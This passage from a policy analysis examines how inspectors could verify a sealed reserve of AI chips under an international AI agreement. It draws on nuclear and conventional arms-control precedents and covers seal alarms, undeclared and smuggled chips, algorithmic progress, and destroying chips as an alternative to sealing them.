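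Under the CFE, a visit ended only when both sides had signed the report. Inspectors and escorts confirmed measurements together as soon as they took them, and any question they couldn't settle went into the report with the host's explanation and photographs. A chip inspection report could use the same form, listing every seal inspectors checked and every container they opened. Signing it should mean only that both sides agree on what happened during the visit. If a laboratory still has to examine the seals, the report has to mark the results of the seal checks as provisional.

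At the assumed speeds, two pairs of inspectors take about seven and a half hours to check 100 seals and open ten containers. The briefing, the container count and the report would together add about two hours for each inspector, so the visit needs five person-days instead of four. Twelve small visits a year would then take 60 person-days instead of 48.

### What the host may cover

Under the CFE treaty, a host could shroud sensitive equipment, keep inspectors out of "sensitive points", and refuse to open any container that measured less than two metres in one dimension. The escort could also refuse entry to any room that people could reach only through doors up to two metres wide. These exceptions were safe because a tank doesn't fit through such a door. Applied to chips, they would let the host refuse nearly every request, since a container for one rack only needs to be about a metre wide.

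New START offers a better model. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads on a missile, but inspectors still had to be able to see how many there were. Chips that anyone can buy hardly need covers, but the owner of a chip designed for its own data centres could cover the circuit board and leave the number of processors visible. A powered test would show their speed without revealing the design.

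The host can protect secrets more easily by keeping them out of the store. Besides removing the storage drives, the host can take customers' labels off the racks and choose a building with nothing else of interest in it. Inspectors could then walk through the whole building, and the host would not have to negotiate over each closed door.

Inspections need a separate rule for photographs. The CFE Treaty allowed 35mm and instant-print cameras, and inspectors had to say in advance when they planned to take pictures. With digital cameras, the host could supply the camera and both sides could keep identical copies of the files, provided the inspectors had tested the camera first.

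Finally, the host will want to know where the ledger goes. The CFE prohibited publishing anything from an inspection without the inspecting state's consent, and gave the inspected state no veto. *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require the inspectorate's information division to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. A chip agreement should also require the host's consent before anyone publishes serial numbers.

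### Repairs, replacements and withdrawals

Some openings are legitimate, and the CFE has the most detailed rules for them. The right-hand column is inferred from those rules and from chip sizes and speeds.

| Reason | CFE rule for stored arms | Possible rule for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Up to 10 per cent or ten items of each category, whichever is less, may be outside the site without notice | No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside sealed containers at once, and inspectors present when a seal comes off |
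| Temporary use | 42 days' notice with dates, place and purpose; return within 42 days; a ceiling on the total outside | 42 days' notice; only in a monitored data centre |
| Replacement | Allowed, with notice of number, location, type and disposition | New chips arrive and pass a test before old ones leave; total computing power may not rise |
| Emergency | Bridge-laying vehicles may leave during floods, with notice at the time | Move closed containers at once, give notice within the hour, and let inspectors check every seal |

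The CFE's repair rule would be too loose for chips. If the ten items were trays of four chips, the host could keep 40 chips outside the store without telling anyone. If each chip equals one H100, 40 of them would need almost two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but they would still far exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100 equivalents. If each chip equals four H100s, that limit allows only one tray outside the store at a time.

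Hosts can accept such a tight limit because sealed chips rarely need urgent repair. Unlike a leaking tank, a dead accelerator doesn't get worse if left alone. If inspectors come about once a month, the host can save its repairs for their visits, so its staff never have to break a seal without them. Faults in the building, such as a leaking roof or a failed dehumidifier, can be urgent, but workers can usually fix those without opening a container.

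The CFE's rule fails most clearly for temporary use. Returning a tank after a 42-day exercise undoes the withdrawal. But in the same 42 days, 689 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the reserve, could complete 10²⁴ operations, and the host could return every chip on time and keep the trained model. Withdrawn chips therefore have to go somewhere inspectors can monitor what they compute, and inspectors again have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. The notice period carries over better, because 42 days is longer than the estimated 30 it takes to install diverted racks and finish a forbidden run. The other party would have time to object before the chips left.

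When a host replaces chips, inspectors must account for the difference in computing power. The CFE required no such adjustment, since it counted an old tank and a new one as one tank each. Suppose the host exchanges 1,000 model A chips, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, for 1,000 of model B, at 4 each. The reserve gains 1,500 H100-equivalents. To keep the reserve's computing power constant, the host may put in only 625 model B chips. The 1,000 old chips still work, so they must go to a monitored data centre, or inspectors must watch the host destroy them.

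In a fire or flood, the host can't wait for inspectors. It should move the containers unopened and record which lorry took each one. If the inspectors arrive to find the seals still intact, they can check 1,000 closed containers instead of recounting 72,000 chips.

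## Responding to a broken seal, a missing chip or a refused visit

Inspectors will find broken seals, missing chips and locked gates even when the host is honest, because forklifts snag wires, clerks mistype serial numbers and governments close roads. The parties should agree how to handle each event before anyone has something to hide. No published proposal appears to cover this for stored chips, so the procedure below is inferred from nuclear practice.

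| Event | Innocent explanations | Guilty explanations | Evidence that helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken seal | A snagged wire, corrosion, poor fitting, a faulty reader | Someone took chips out, ran them in place or practised defeating the seal | Camera and power records, the container's contents |
| Missing chip | A ledger error, an unrecorded repair, theft by an employee | Diversion by the host, or a loan to fill a gap in another store | Manufacturers' records, repair logs, a count of the host's other stores |
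| Refused visit | War, an epidemic, a fire, a dispute over a visa | The host needs time to return chips or finish a run, or is preparing to leave the agreement | The length of the refusal, the access the host offers instead |

A refused visit gives inspectors nothing to examine, so they have to judge it mainly by how long the refusal lasts. A host might need only two or three weeks to install and use diverted chips. A two-day delay therefore matters little, but three weeks could be long enough for a whole diversion.

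The host may also allow only part of a visit. In 1993 North Korea let inspectors maintain their seals and cameras but blocked wider checks. The IAEA says its Director General had reported by December that this access no longer gave any meaningful assurance. A chip host that lets inspectors change batteries but not open containers should likewise be treated as having refused the visit.

### From the alarm to the report

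When inspectors find a broken seal, they stop all movement in and out of the store. They photograph the seal in place, fit a temporary one beside it and leave someone with the container. Before the host sees any camera pictures, it writes down what it thinks happened, so that it can't fit its account to the pictures.

Inspectors then review the camera, door and power records back to the last time they found that seal intact, which could be a year earlier. The host's staff open the container, and a pair of inspectors scans its 18 trays and opens each one. This takes about three and a half hours at the speeds assumed for the baseline count. The inspectors compare serial numbers and glitter patterns, and power up some trays in case someone has swapped in dead boards.

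If a chip is missing or the records show an unexplained visitor, inspectors widen the sample. They could use the large visit described earlier, checking every seal and opening 42 containers at random. They should also open the damaged container's neighbours and any others with seals from the same batch. They must open these in addition to the 42 random ones, because the calculated chance of detection applies only to a random sample.

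The host then responds to the findings, as Iraq did when IAEA inspectors returned in late 2002 after being away since late 1998. They found that 32 tonnes of HMX, a powerful explosive, was missing from sealed storage at a site called Al Qaqaa. Albright and Hinderstein (2004), of the Institute for Science and International Security, report that Iraq said it had used the HMX in industry. Bombing in December 1998 had destroyed its nitric acid plant, so it could not make new explosives for some time. The IAEA found this explanation credible. Iraq had moved another tonne to a nearby establishment, and returned it when the agency told it to. Chips, unlike explosives, are not used up, so inspectors can ask a host to produce any chips it says it has borrowed.

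The inspectorate should send the parties a short factual notice within a day and a full report within a week, since a later report might arrive after a forbidden run has finished. Inspectors should report what they found and how sure they are. The parties can then decide whether the findings amount to a violation.

### What a recount can restore

A reserve has a closed list of chips with known identities. If inspectors find every chip on the list after a gap in the record, none is missing, however long the gap lasted. The IAEA had no such list for Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. As the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) notes, the agency had also lost track of their production, so inspectors could count every centrifuge Iran showed them and still not know how many existed.

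Past use is harder to establish, because a chip looks the same after a training run. Inspectors can still calculate the most computation the host could have run. At 40 per cent of full speed, one container of 72 H100s performs about 7 × 10²² operations in 30 days, less than a tenth of the 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues would prohibit. All 1,000 containers together would pass 10²⁴ in under ten hours.

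The length of the gap and the building's power supply therefore both matter. To perform 10²⁴ operations in a two-day gap, a host would have to run about 200 racks, which draw 24 megawatts. A warehouse with a 50-kilowatt cable can't supply that, and two days are too short to install the racks elsewhere and bring them back. So if inspectors recount the chips and find them all in place, they can rule out a forbidden run as well as a theft. After a two-month gap, they can't rule out a forbidden run unless passive seals have survived. In a data centre with power beside the racks, even a two-day gap may be too long to rule one out.

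### Five false alarms a year

Suppose each of the 1,000 containers has one seal, and 0.5 per cent of seals fail by accident each year. Inspectors should expect five alarms a year even if the host never touches a container. If the failures are independent, a year without an alarm would occur about once in 150 years.

To find out how much one alarm proves, inspectors also need a starting estimate of how often the host cheats. Let them expect one secret opening in the whole reserve every ten years, or a chance of 1 in 10,000 for a given container in a given year. As in the earlier examples, a seal reveals 90 per cent of openings. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that someone secretly opened a container whose seal has failed:

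P(opened | alarm) = P(alarm | opened) × P(opened) ÷ [P(alarm | opened) × P(opened) + P(alarm | not opened) × P(not opened)]

= 0.9 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.005 × 0.9999) ≈ 1.8 per cent

Over ten years, about 50 failures are accidental and one is caused by somebody opening a container. After an alarm, a secret opening is nearly 180 times as likely as it was before, but an accident is still far more likely.

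A second sign changes this quickly if it is independent of the first. Each row of the table adds one finding to those above it. The camera and recount figures are invented.

| Finding | Chance of it after a secret opening | Chance of it otherwise | Probability of a secret opening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None yet | n/a | n/a | 0.01% |
| The seal has failed | 90% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| The camera shows an undeclared person at the container | 80% | 1% | 59% |
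| The recount finds a tray missing | 90% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

If the camera works and shows nobody, the probability falls to 0.4 per cent instead of rising to 59.

The camera adds far less when one event explains both the broken seal and the person in the picture. Suppose workers bumping into containers cause half of all accidental failures. The camera would then show a person in half of the innocent cases, and the picture would raise the probability only from 1.8 to 2.8 per cent. Inspectors therefore have to check whether the person had a declared reason to be there, such as repairing a light.

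Inspectors can also learn more from the number of alarms than from any one of them. If accidents cause five alarms in an average year, they would cause ten or more in about one year in 30. A host that secretly opened 14 containers would add about 13 alarms, bringing the total to around 18. Accidents alone would cause at least that many in only about five years in a million.

Fully recounting five containers would take a pair of inspectors about 18 hours a year, so they have time to recount the contents every time a seal fails. If they always recount, they don't have to decide whether they suspect the host before acting, and the host has less reason to treat a recount as an accusation.

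### Seals cut in the open at Yongbyon

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon, and the IAEA kept inspectors there. On 12 December 2002 North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove the seals and cameras. The IAEA urged North Korea to leave them in place and proposed a meeting of experts.

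The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes what happened next. On 21 December, inspectors reported that the North Koreans had cut most of the seals at the frozen five-megawatt reactor. The next day, the North Koreans cut every seal and disabled every camera at the pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium. On 23 and 24 December, they removed seals at the fuel fabrication and plutonium plants. On 27 December, North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to go on 31 December.

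Inspectors learned of the breach as it happened. According to the IAEA, they watched North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. The inspectors took home the cut seals and the recordings from 15 cameras. To regain continuity of knowledge, the agency needed to put its equipment back and measure the nuclear material again, but it could do neither without North Korea's consent.

On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's board passed a resolution that deplored North Korea's actions and asked the Director General for an urgent report, but USINFO (2003) noted that the resolution set no deadline. Four days later, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear device. Its nuclear programme has continued to grow. The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026) reports IAEA findings that another uranium enrichment plant, at Kangson,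 appears to have started operating in January 2026.

North Korea and the IAEA also disagreed about who had authority over the seals. North Korea argued that the freeze came from its deal with the United States and did not concern the IAEA. The agency replied that a separate safeguards agreement still applied, and sent a list of the equipment that had to stay. A chip agreement could prevent this argument by stating which seals remain in place during a dispute and who may remove them.

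### Iran's stored centrifuges

Iran's surplus centrifuges are the closest nuclear precedent for a sealed chip reserve, because Iran kept working machines that it had agreed not to run. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to reduce the number of centrifuges of its main model from nearly 20,000 to 6,100. The rest went into storage at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. IAEA (2016) shows that some more advanced centrifuges were stored there too, and Amano (2017), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran*, confirmed that Iran had also moved its surplus from the Fordow plant to Natanz. In September 2016 the IAEA reported that every stored centrifuge had stayed under its monitoring.

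The arrangement ended openly and in stages. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to drop its commitments a year later. From 23 February 2021, Iran no longer let inspectors verify that the stored centrifuges were still in storage (IAEA, 2024). In June 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to remove the equipment it had installed for the deal. Inspectors took down 27 cameras and other monitors in three days and left them on site under seal (IAEA, 2023).

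The monitoring therefore never had to expose a secret removal. By June 2025 Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges at its declared enrichment plants, but this total doesn't show how many came from storage and how many were new.

That month, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran later readmitted them to undamaged sites but not to the ones that had been hit. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), published in February, the IAEA could not provide any information on the current number of centrifuges. It had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for more than eight months, though it aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within a month. The situation worsened after a second war began on 28 February. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with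 US war deadlocked* reports that on 13 November inspectors still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of near-bomb-grade uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched material.

Iran's refusal may have both an innocent and a guilty explanation, because bombing gives a host real reasons to keep visitors out and also good cover for moving material. Iran told the agency in February that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Director General, Rafael Grossi, answered that Iran's duty to cooperate could not depend on the removal of threats. In September, the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, cited the agency's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

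Nuclear rules partly cover emergencies such as attacks and earthquakes. After one, Iran must send the IAEA a special report on the location and condition of its nuclear material, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The host of a bombed chip store could likewise be required to report within a few days where each container was, even if inspectors could not visit until later. Inspectors could not rely on this report, but they could later check it against what they found.

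### The bunkers at Al Qaqaa

After Iraq had accounted for the 32 tonnes, about 195 tonnes of HMX remained at Al Qaqaa in nine sealed bunkers. The IAEA checked the stock in January 2003 and found the seals intact in early March. Its inspectors left shortly before the American-led invasion that month. RFE/RL (2004) reports that the United States then barred them from returning, although the Arms Control Association notes that they made two visits to a different site.

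The IAEA heard nothing more officially until 10 October 2004, when an Iraqi ministry wrote that the HMX had disappeared after 9 April 2003 "through the theft and looting of the governmental installations". Another 147 tonnes of explosives, which the agency had monitored but not sealed, were also missing. The IAEA checked that the letter was genuine and on 15 October told the multinational force in Iraq, hoping the force could recover the explosives before the loss became public. Ten days later, the press reported the loss, and Annan (2004), in *Letter dated 25 October 2004 from the Secretary-General*, passed the agency's account to the Security Council.

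The IAEA thus learned of the loss some 18 months after the looting began. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Explosives disappear from Iraqi facility*, an American team had inspected the site in May 2003 and found no sign of explosives under UN seal. But neither Iraq nor the United States had sent the IAEA the reports they owed on changes at monitored sites.

No one could say for certain what had happened to the explosives. Albright and Hinderstein compared satellite photographs from November 2003 with the list of sealed bunkers and found at least four of the nine still standing. They concluded that looters could have emptied these bunkers after American troops had visited the site, but they could not rule out that the troops had destroyed the explosives. A television crew had filmed an intact seal on one bunker door, but no inspectors were there, so nobody was responsible for checking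 that seal again.

### Detecting a breach and stopping it

A seal helps only if someone checks it and can act on what it shows. Inspectors at Yongbyon detected the breach as it happened but could not stop it, and at Al Qaqaa they would have needed someone on site to detect the loss as well as to prevent it.

The sampling calculations don't apply to a host that leaves the agreement openly, since it has nothing to hide. The other parties then depend on the time it takes to restart the chips. A host installing five racks a day in a hall with spare power would need 14 days to install 70 racks and about six more to complete 10²⁴ operations, not counting transport and testing. Installing all 1,000 racks at that rate would take 200 days. If the racks had stayed in their data centre, the host could reconnect them in days or weeks, and the whole reserve could then complete 10²⁴ operations in less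 than ten hours.

An agreement can also require notice of withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, but at Yongbyon only nine days passed between North Korea's letter and the first report of cut seals. Parties to a chip agreement could require a notice period longer than the time needed to install the chips, with the seals left in place until it ends. A host that cut them early would at least make its intentions clear. The other parties could use the notice period to negotiate, stop selling the host equipment or prepare to unseal their own chips.

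### When doubts compound

Most disputes will be less clear than Yongbyon. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) argues that doubts in AI verification reinforce one another. Daley considers an American–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Fear of espionage leads each state to limit what inspectors see, which leaves more uncertainty about compliance. Domestic opponents use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of espionage. Better AI analysis can make this worse, because a tool that finds hidden training runs can also extract secrets from ordinary compliance data.

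Daley's historical example is the 1963 failure of talks on a complete nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, rather than a technical calculation.

Iran's dispute with the IAEA has some of the same features. According to The Business Times, Iran accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. When Washington offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. IAEA head Rafael Grossi had to promise new efforts to protect confidential information while asking for more access.

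Sealed chips should produce less of this friction than working ones because they reveal no workloads, but a failed seal could still start the cycle. If one party expected ten secret openings a year and another expected one every ten years, the first would start with a 1 in 100 chance that any given container had been secretly opened. After a single alarm, Bayes' rule would raise that party's estimate to 65 per cent, but the more trusting party's to only 1.8 per cent. Both would have calculated correctly, and the more suspicious party would ask to see the host's other buildings.

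Daley's remedies include joint tests of what the methods can detect, a rapid process for challenges, and graduated consequences such as more inspections or the suspension of market access. For a sealed reserve, the parties could write the steps down in advance, with deadlines:

| Trigger | Automatic response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One failed seal, correct contents and no second sign | New seal and an entry in the log | Same visit |
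| A failed seal with a second sign, or any missing chip | Large visit and a written answer from the host | 7 days |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents still missing, or a visit refused for a week | Visits to the host's spare halls and other stores, and twice as many small visits | 14 days |
| No satisfactory answer by then, or openly cut seals | Suspension of agreed trade, then release of an equal part of the other side's reserve | Immediate |

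If the steps are fixed in advance, the host has little basis for complaining that inspectors are inventing new demands, since it has already accepted each one. Fixed steps also limit delay. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, referred it to the Security Council 15 months later, in September 2026. Automatic steps need no vote, so one party can't block them by objecting, as it could under the CFE treaty.

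These responses can't restrain a host that is willing to accept the penalty. The last one, releasing the other side's chips, restores the balance between the two sides but also puts more computing power into use, which the agreement was meant to prevent. This is why trade measures come first. Daley expects such procedures only to slow the cycle of doubt, because governments still have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept.

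Nuclear practice is a poor guide to that amount. Before the invasion of Iraq, the IAEA could not account for 3 of the 141 tonnes declared of another explosive, RDX, or about 2 per cent. The same share of the chip reserve would be more than 1,500 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in 19 days.

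## What a correct count leaves unknown, and the alternatives to sealing

Suppose inspectors find all 1,000 containers closed, every seal intact, and the 72,000 chips inside to be the right ones and still working. The host may still be training a forbidden model on undeclared chips or on chips it bought later. Algorithms may also have improved so much that training such a model takes far fewer chips than the parties assumed when they signed the agreement.

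### Chips that nobody declared

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It has traced only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total, to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources.

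Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to China, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, about 14 times as many as the example reserve holds.

Some of the missing chips crossed a border illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore omit about a third of the country's computing power.

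Inspectors can look for such chips in sales records, but buyers can make them hard to spot. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, draws on Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips in that time, for about $1.7 million. Buyers often included restricted Nvidia chips in large orders that covered many products and vendors. If each of the 56 chips equalled an H100, together they would be more than three times what Scher and colleagues would allow in one unmonitored place.

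### A small omission and a deep cut

The larger the share of chips an agreement puts into storage, the more each undeclared chip matters. Suppose a host has a million chips, may keep 100,000 running and must store the rest. If it hides 50,000, inspectors see 950,000, seal 850,000 and leave the permitted 100,000. The host then has 150,000 chips available, 50 per cent more than the parties intended, although inspectors missed only 5 per cent of its stock.

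| Share of its chips the host may keep | Share it has if it hides another 5% | Excess over the limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 1% | 6% | 500% |

The parties could reduce the gain from hiding chips by fixing the number that must be sealed instead of the number that stays out, though no source sets this out for chips. If the host must seal 900,000 chips and has hidden 50,000, it has to seal 50,000 others that it could have kept. It ends up with 100,000 chips, as intended, but half of them are running where inspectors cannot see them.

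This works only if the parties can estimate the host's total without relying on its declaration. If the host has 1,000,000 chips but the parties estimate 950,000 and require 90 per cent of that, it seals 855,000 and keeps 145,000, which restores most of the advantage of hiding the chips.

### Why small hidden sites are the hardest to find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, bringing new chips under control, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to the first task. In their view, the search for hidden chips will fail earliest if the amount of computing that the parties consider dangerous falls. Inspectors can check a chip they already have in view however low the limit is, but a lower limit means they must also find smaller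 hidden sites, which give off fewer signs.

The descriptions in the table come from their analysis. The last column again assumes 40 per cent of maximum speed.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large load and cooling plant | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or chillers too large for the building | 3 days |
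| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 289 days |

The smaller the site inspectors are looking for, the more innocent buildings they have to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. The smaller data centres also have to be distinguished from millions of ordinary businesses with similar electricity bills. Even a steady 10-megawatt load could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

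Satellites are the main way to find large sites without the host's help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using the images as one independent check among several, since company publications alone are not reliable enough. Koopmanschap and Barten base their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents on Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that the threshold depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The owners of the data centres in Clymer's sample weren't trying to hide them, and a site that a host deliberately hides could be harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

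How much this matters depends on the training limit. A site near the edge of what satellites can find could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations in only three days. Two of the other proposals in the comparison prohibit training only above 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same site almost eight years to reach.

A host could also split its hidden chips among many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Scher and colleagues' agreement, later found that the agreement's rules made this too easy, because thousands of chips, in groups too small to require registration, could train a model together over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In its simulations, this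 change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The simulations extrapolate from published experiments to sizes that nobody has attempted, so the real effect could differ a good deal.

Technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of such sites, and MIRI thinks the host could never be sure that every technician would keep quiet. MIRI's agreement would reward and protect whistleblowers. Whistleblowers would help much less with a single site of 1,000 chips, which might need only a few trusted staff. They would also need to be able to reach someone abroad, which is harder in some countries than in others.

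Challenge inspections can produce evidence where there was only a rumour or a satellite picture, but somebody first has to suspect a particular building. Inspectors who reach one site in a distributed network may find traffic that leads them to the other sites, though MIRI admits that the host can obstruct them with private networks and misleading traffic.

These checks would probably miss some chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. Half a per cent of today's 20.2 million chips is about 100,000. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo argues that the world could tolerate a project of roughly this size for a couple of years, because declared projects with nearly all the chips would stay ahead of it. He says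 that anyone who thinks 100,000 chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect today's largest projects to do it in much less time.

Kokotajlo's argument assumes that the declared chips are running, so it weakens as more of them go into storage. If the parties sealed 90 per cent of the declared chips, the hidden 0.5 per cent would make up nearly 5 per cent of those still running. If they sealed every declared chip, only the hidden chips would be running. Sealing a reserve therefore requires a better search for undeclared chips than an agreement that lets most chips run under supervision.

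### New chips in place of the sealed ones

If the rules of a reserve cover only the chips inside it, a host can obey them all and still replace the chips it sealed. Suppose it owns a million H100-equivalents, seals half of them and buys another 200,000 a year. After two and a half years it is running a million again, and has 500,000 more in the reserve. The agreement therefore has to limit the chips the host runs, or require new ones to go straight into the reserve or a monitored data centre.

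Production is easier to watch than the existing stock because a few companies control it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three firms make the fast memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten would have the parties track each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the building where it is installed. Any factory that the parties couldn't track would have to stop production. If this worked, hidden stocks couldn't grow, and inspectors would need to search for undeclared chips only when the agreement began.

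Tracking is weakest for chips that the host country makes itself. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that tracking succeeds, and do not examine how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement. Outside estimates cannot yet replace tracking, since those of Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, differed by 50 per cent on how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025. Inspectors would need to be inside the factories, where owners have far more secrets to protect than in a warehouse of finished boards.

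Another weakness is that small numbers of chips can be stolen between the factory and the data centre. A secret factory is less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant able to make frontier chips would be too large and complex to hide. A secret plant would be more practical if simpler chips became good enough for forbidden work, but they expect it would still be easier to find than the computers it supplied.

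For the moment, scarcity also makes replacement slow. In May 2026, CNAS expected chip production to remain the bottleneck for at least another year.

### Better algorithms and older chips

Sealing chips does not stop research. As algorithms improve, a host needs fewer operations, and so fewer chips, to train a model of a given ability. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to force limits on computing down, but they give no rate. The table starts with the 965 H100s that can perform 10²⁴ operations in 30 days and shows, for two assumed rates, how many could train an equally capable model in the same time at later dates.

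| Years after sealing | H100s needed if the computing required halves every year | H100s needed if it falls to a third every year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 965 | 965 |
| 1 | 483 | 322 |
| 3 | 121 | 36 |
| 5 | 30 | 4 |

At the slower rate, a host would need 14 containers at first, two after three years and less than half of one after five. Opening containers at random would then rarely catch a theft large enough to matter, and inspectors would have to rely on checking every seal. At the faster rate, the number of chips needed would fall below 16 within five years, so a host could train the model at a site where Scher and colleagues require no monitoring.

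People disagree about whether algorithmic progress would help such small groups of chips. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement predicts that researchers will publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman even on modest hardware. If so, no restriction on data centres could prevent superhuman AI for long. Another commenter replies that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so it helps only those with large amounts of computing power. According to a comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, sudden leaps that work with far less than frontier computing power have been rare.

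None of these commenters gives a measurement, but how to read the table depends on who is right. If most improvements need large clusters, the number of chips worth detecting will fall much more slowly than either column suggests. Otherwise, a reserve can only delay forbidden work.

The parties can restrict what researchers publish. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* assumes that half of all progress in AI comes from algorithms and data, and half from training compute. It estimates that if companies had to publish their methods, 38 per cent of all progress would leak to covert projects in usable form. Strict secrecy would cut this to 7 per cent, but outsiders would learn almost nothing about whether the declared projects were safe. Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing the software of declared projects to run badly on other hardware.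 Inspectors of a sealed store cannot check either measure.

Better algorithms also increase what the sealed chips can do. If the computing required for a given task halves every year, then after five years the 72,000 sealed chips could do work that would have taken 2.3 million of them on the day inspectors closed the containers. The owner can use methods others have published, so it doesn't have to invent any itself.

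At the same time, the chips fall behind newer ones. Forethought estimates that in Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A reserve that matched the world's computing power in 2030 would equal about one ten-thousandth of the 2040 total. Such a reserve would give its owner little protection unless the newer chips became unavailable. If the parties stopped producing chips instead, the reserve would keep its share of the world total while each chip became more useful. The owner would then value the reserve more, and rivals would have more reason to fear that the owner might reopen it.

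### Destroying the chips or letting them run

Instead of sealing the surplus chips, the parties could destroy them or leave them running under supervision. The table compares the three choices for the example reserve, using the earlier estimates of installation and computing speed.

| | Seal them in a warehouse | Destroy them | Let them run under watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before forbidden work can start again | Weeks for the first racks, 200 days to install all 1,000 | As long as it takes to make and install new chips | Hours |
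| What the owner loses | The use of the chips while they are sealed | The chips | Forbidden uses only |
| What inspectors must check | Seals and samples, for as long as the agreement lasts | Each lot once, before and during destruction | What the chips compute, all the time |
| Can the parties reverse the decision? | Yes | No | Yes |

Destruction is the easiest of the three to check. In the simplest version, each country destroys an agreed fraction of its chips when AI reaches a stated level of capability. Inspectors test a sample and watch the chips go into a shredder. Nobody then has to maintain cameras for ten years or resolve disputes over broken seals, and the next government can't recover the chips by breaking a seal. As long as production remains the bottleneck, replacing the chips would take far longer than reopening a warehouse.

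A destruction deal still needs most of the baseline count, including the powered tests. Undeclared chips and new production undermine such a deal as much as they undermine a reserve. If one side later discovers that the other hid 5 per cent of its stock, it has no stored chips of its own to bring back into use to restore the balance.

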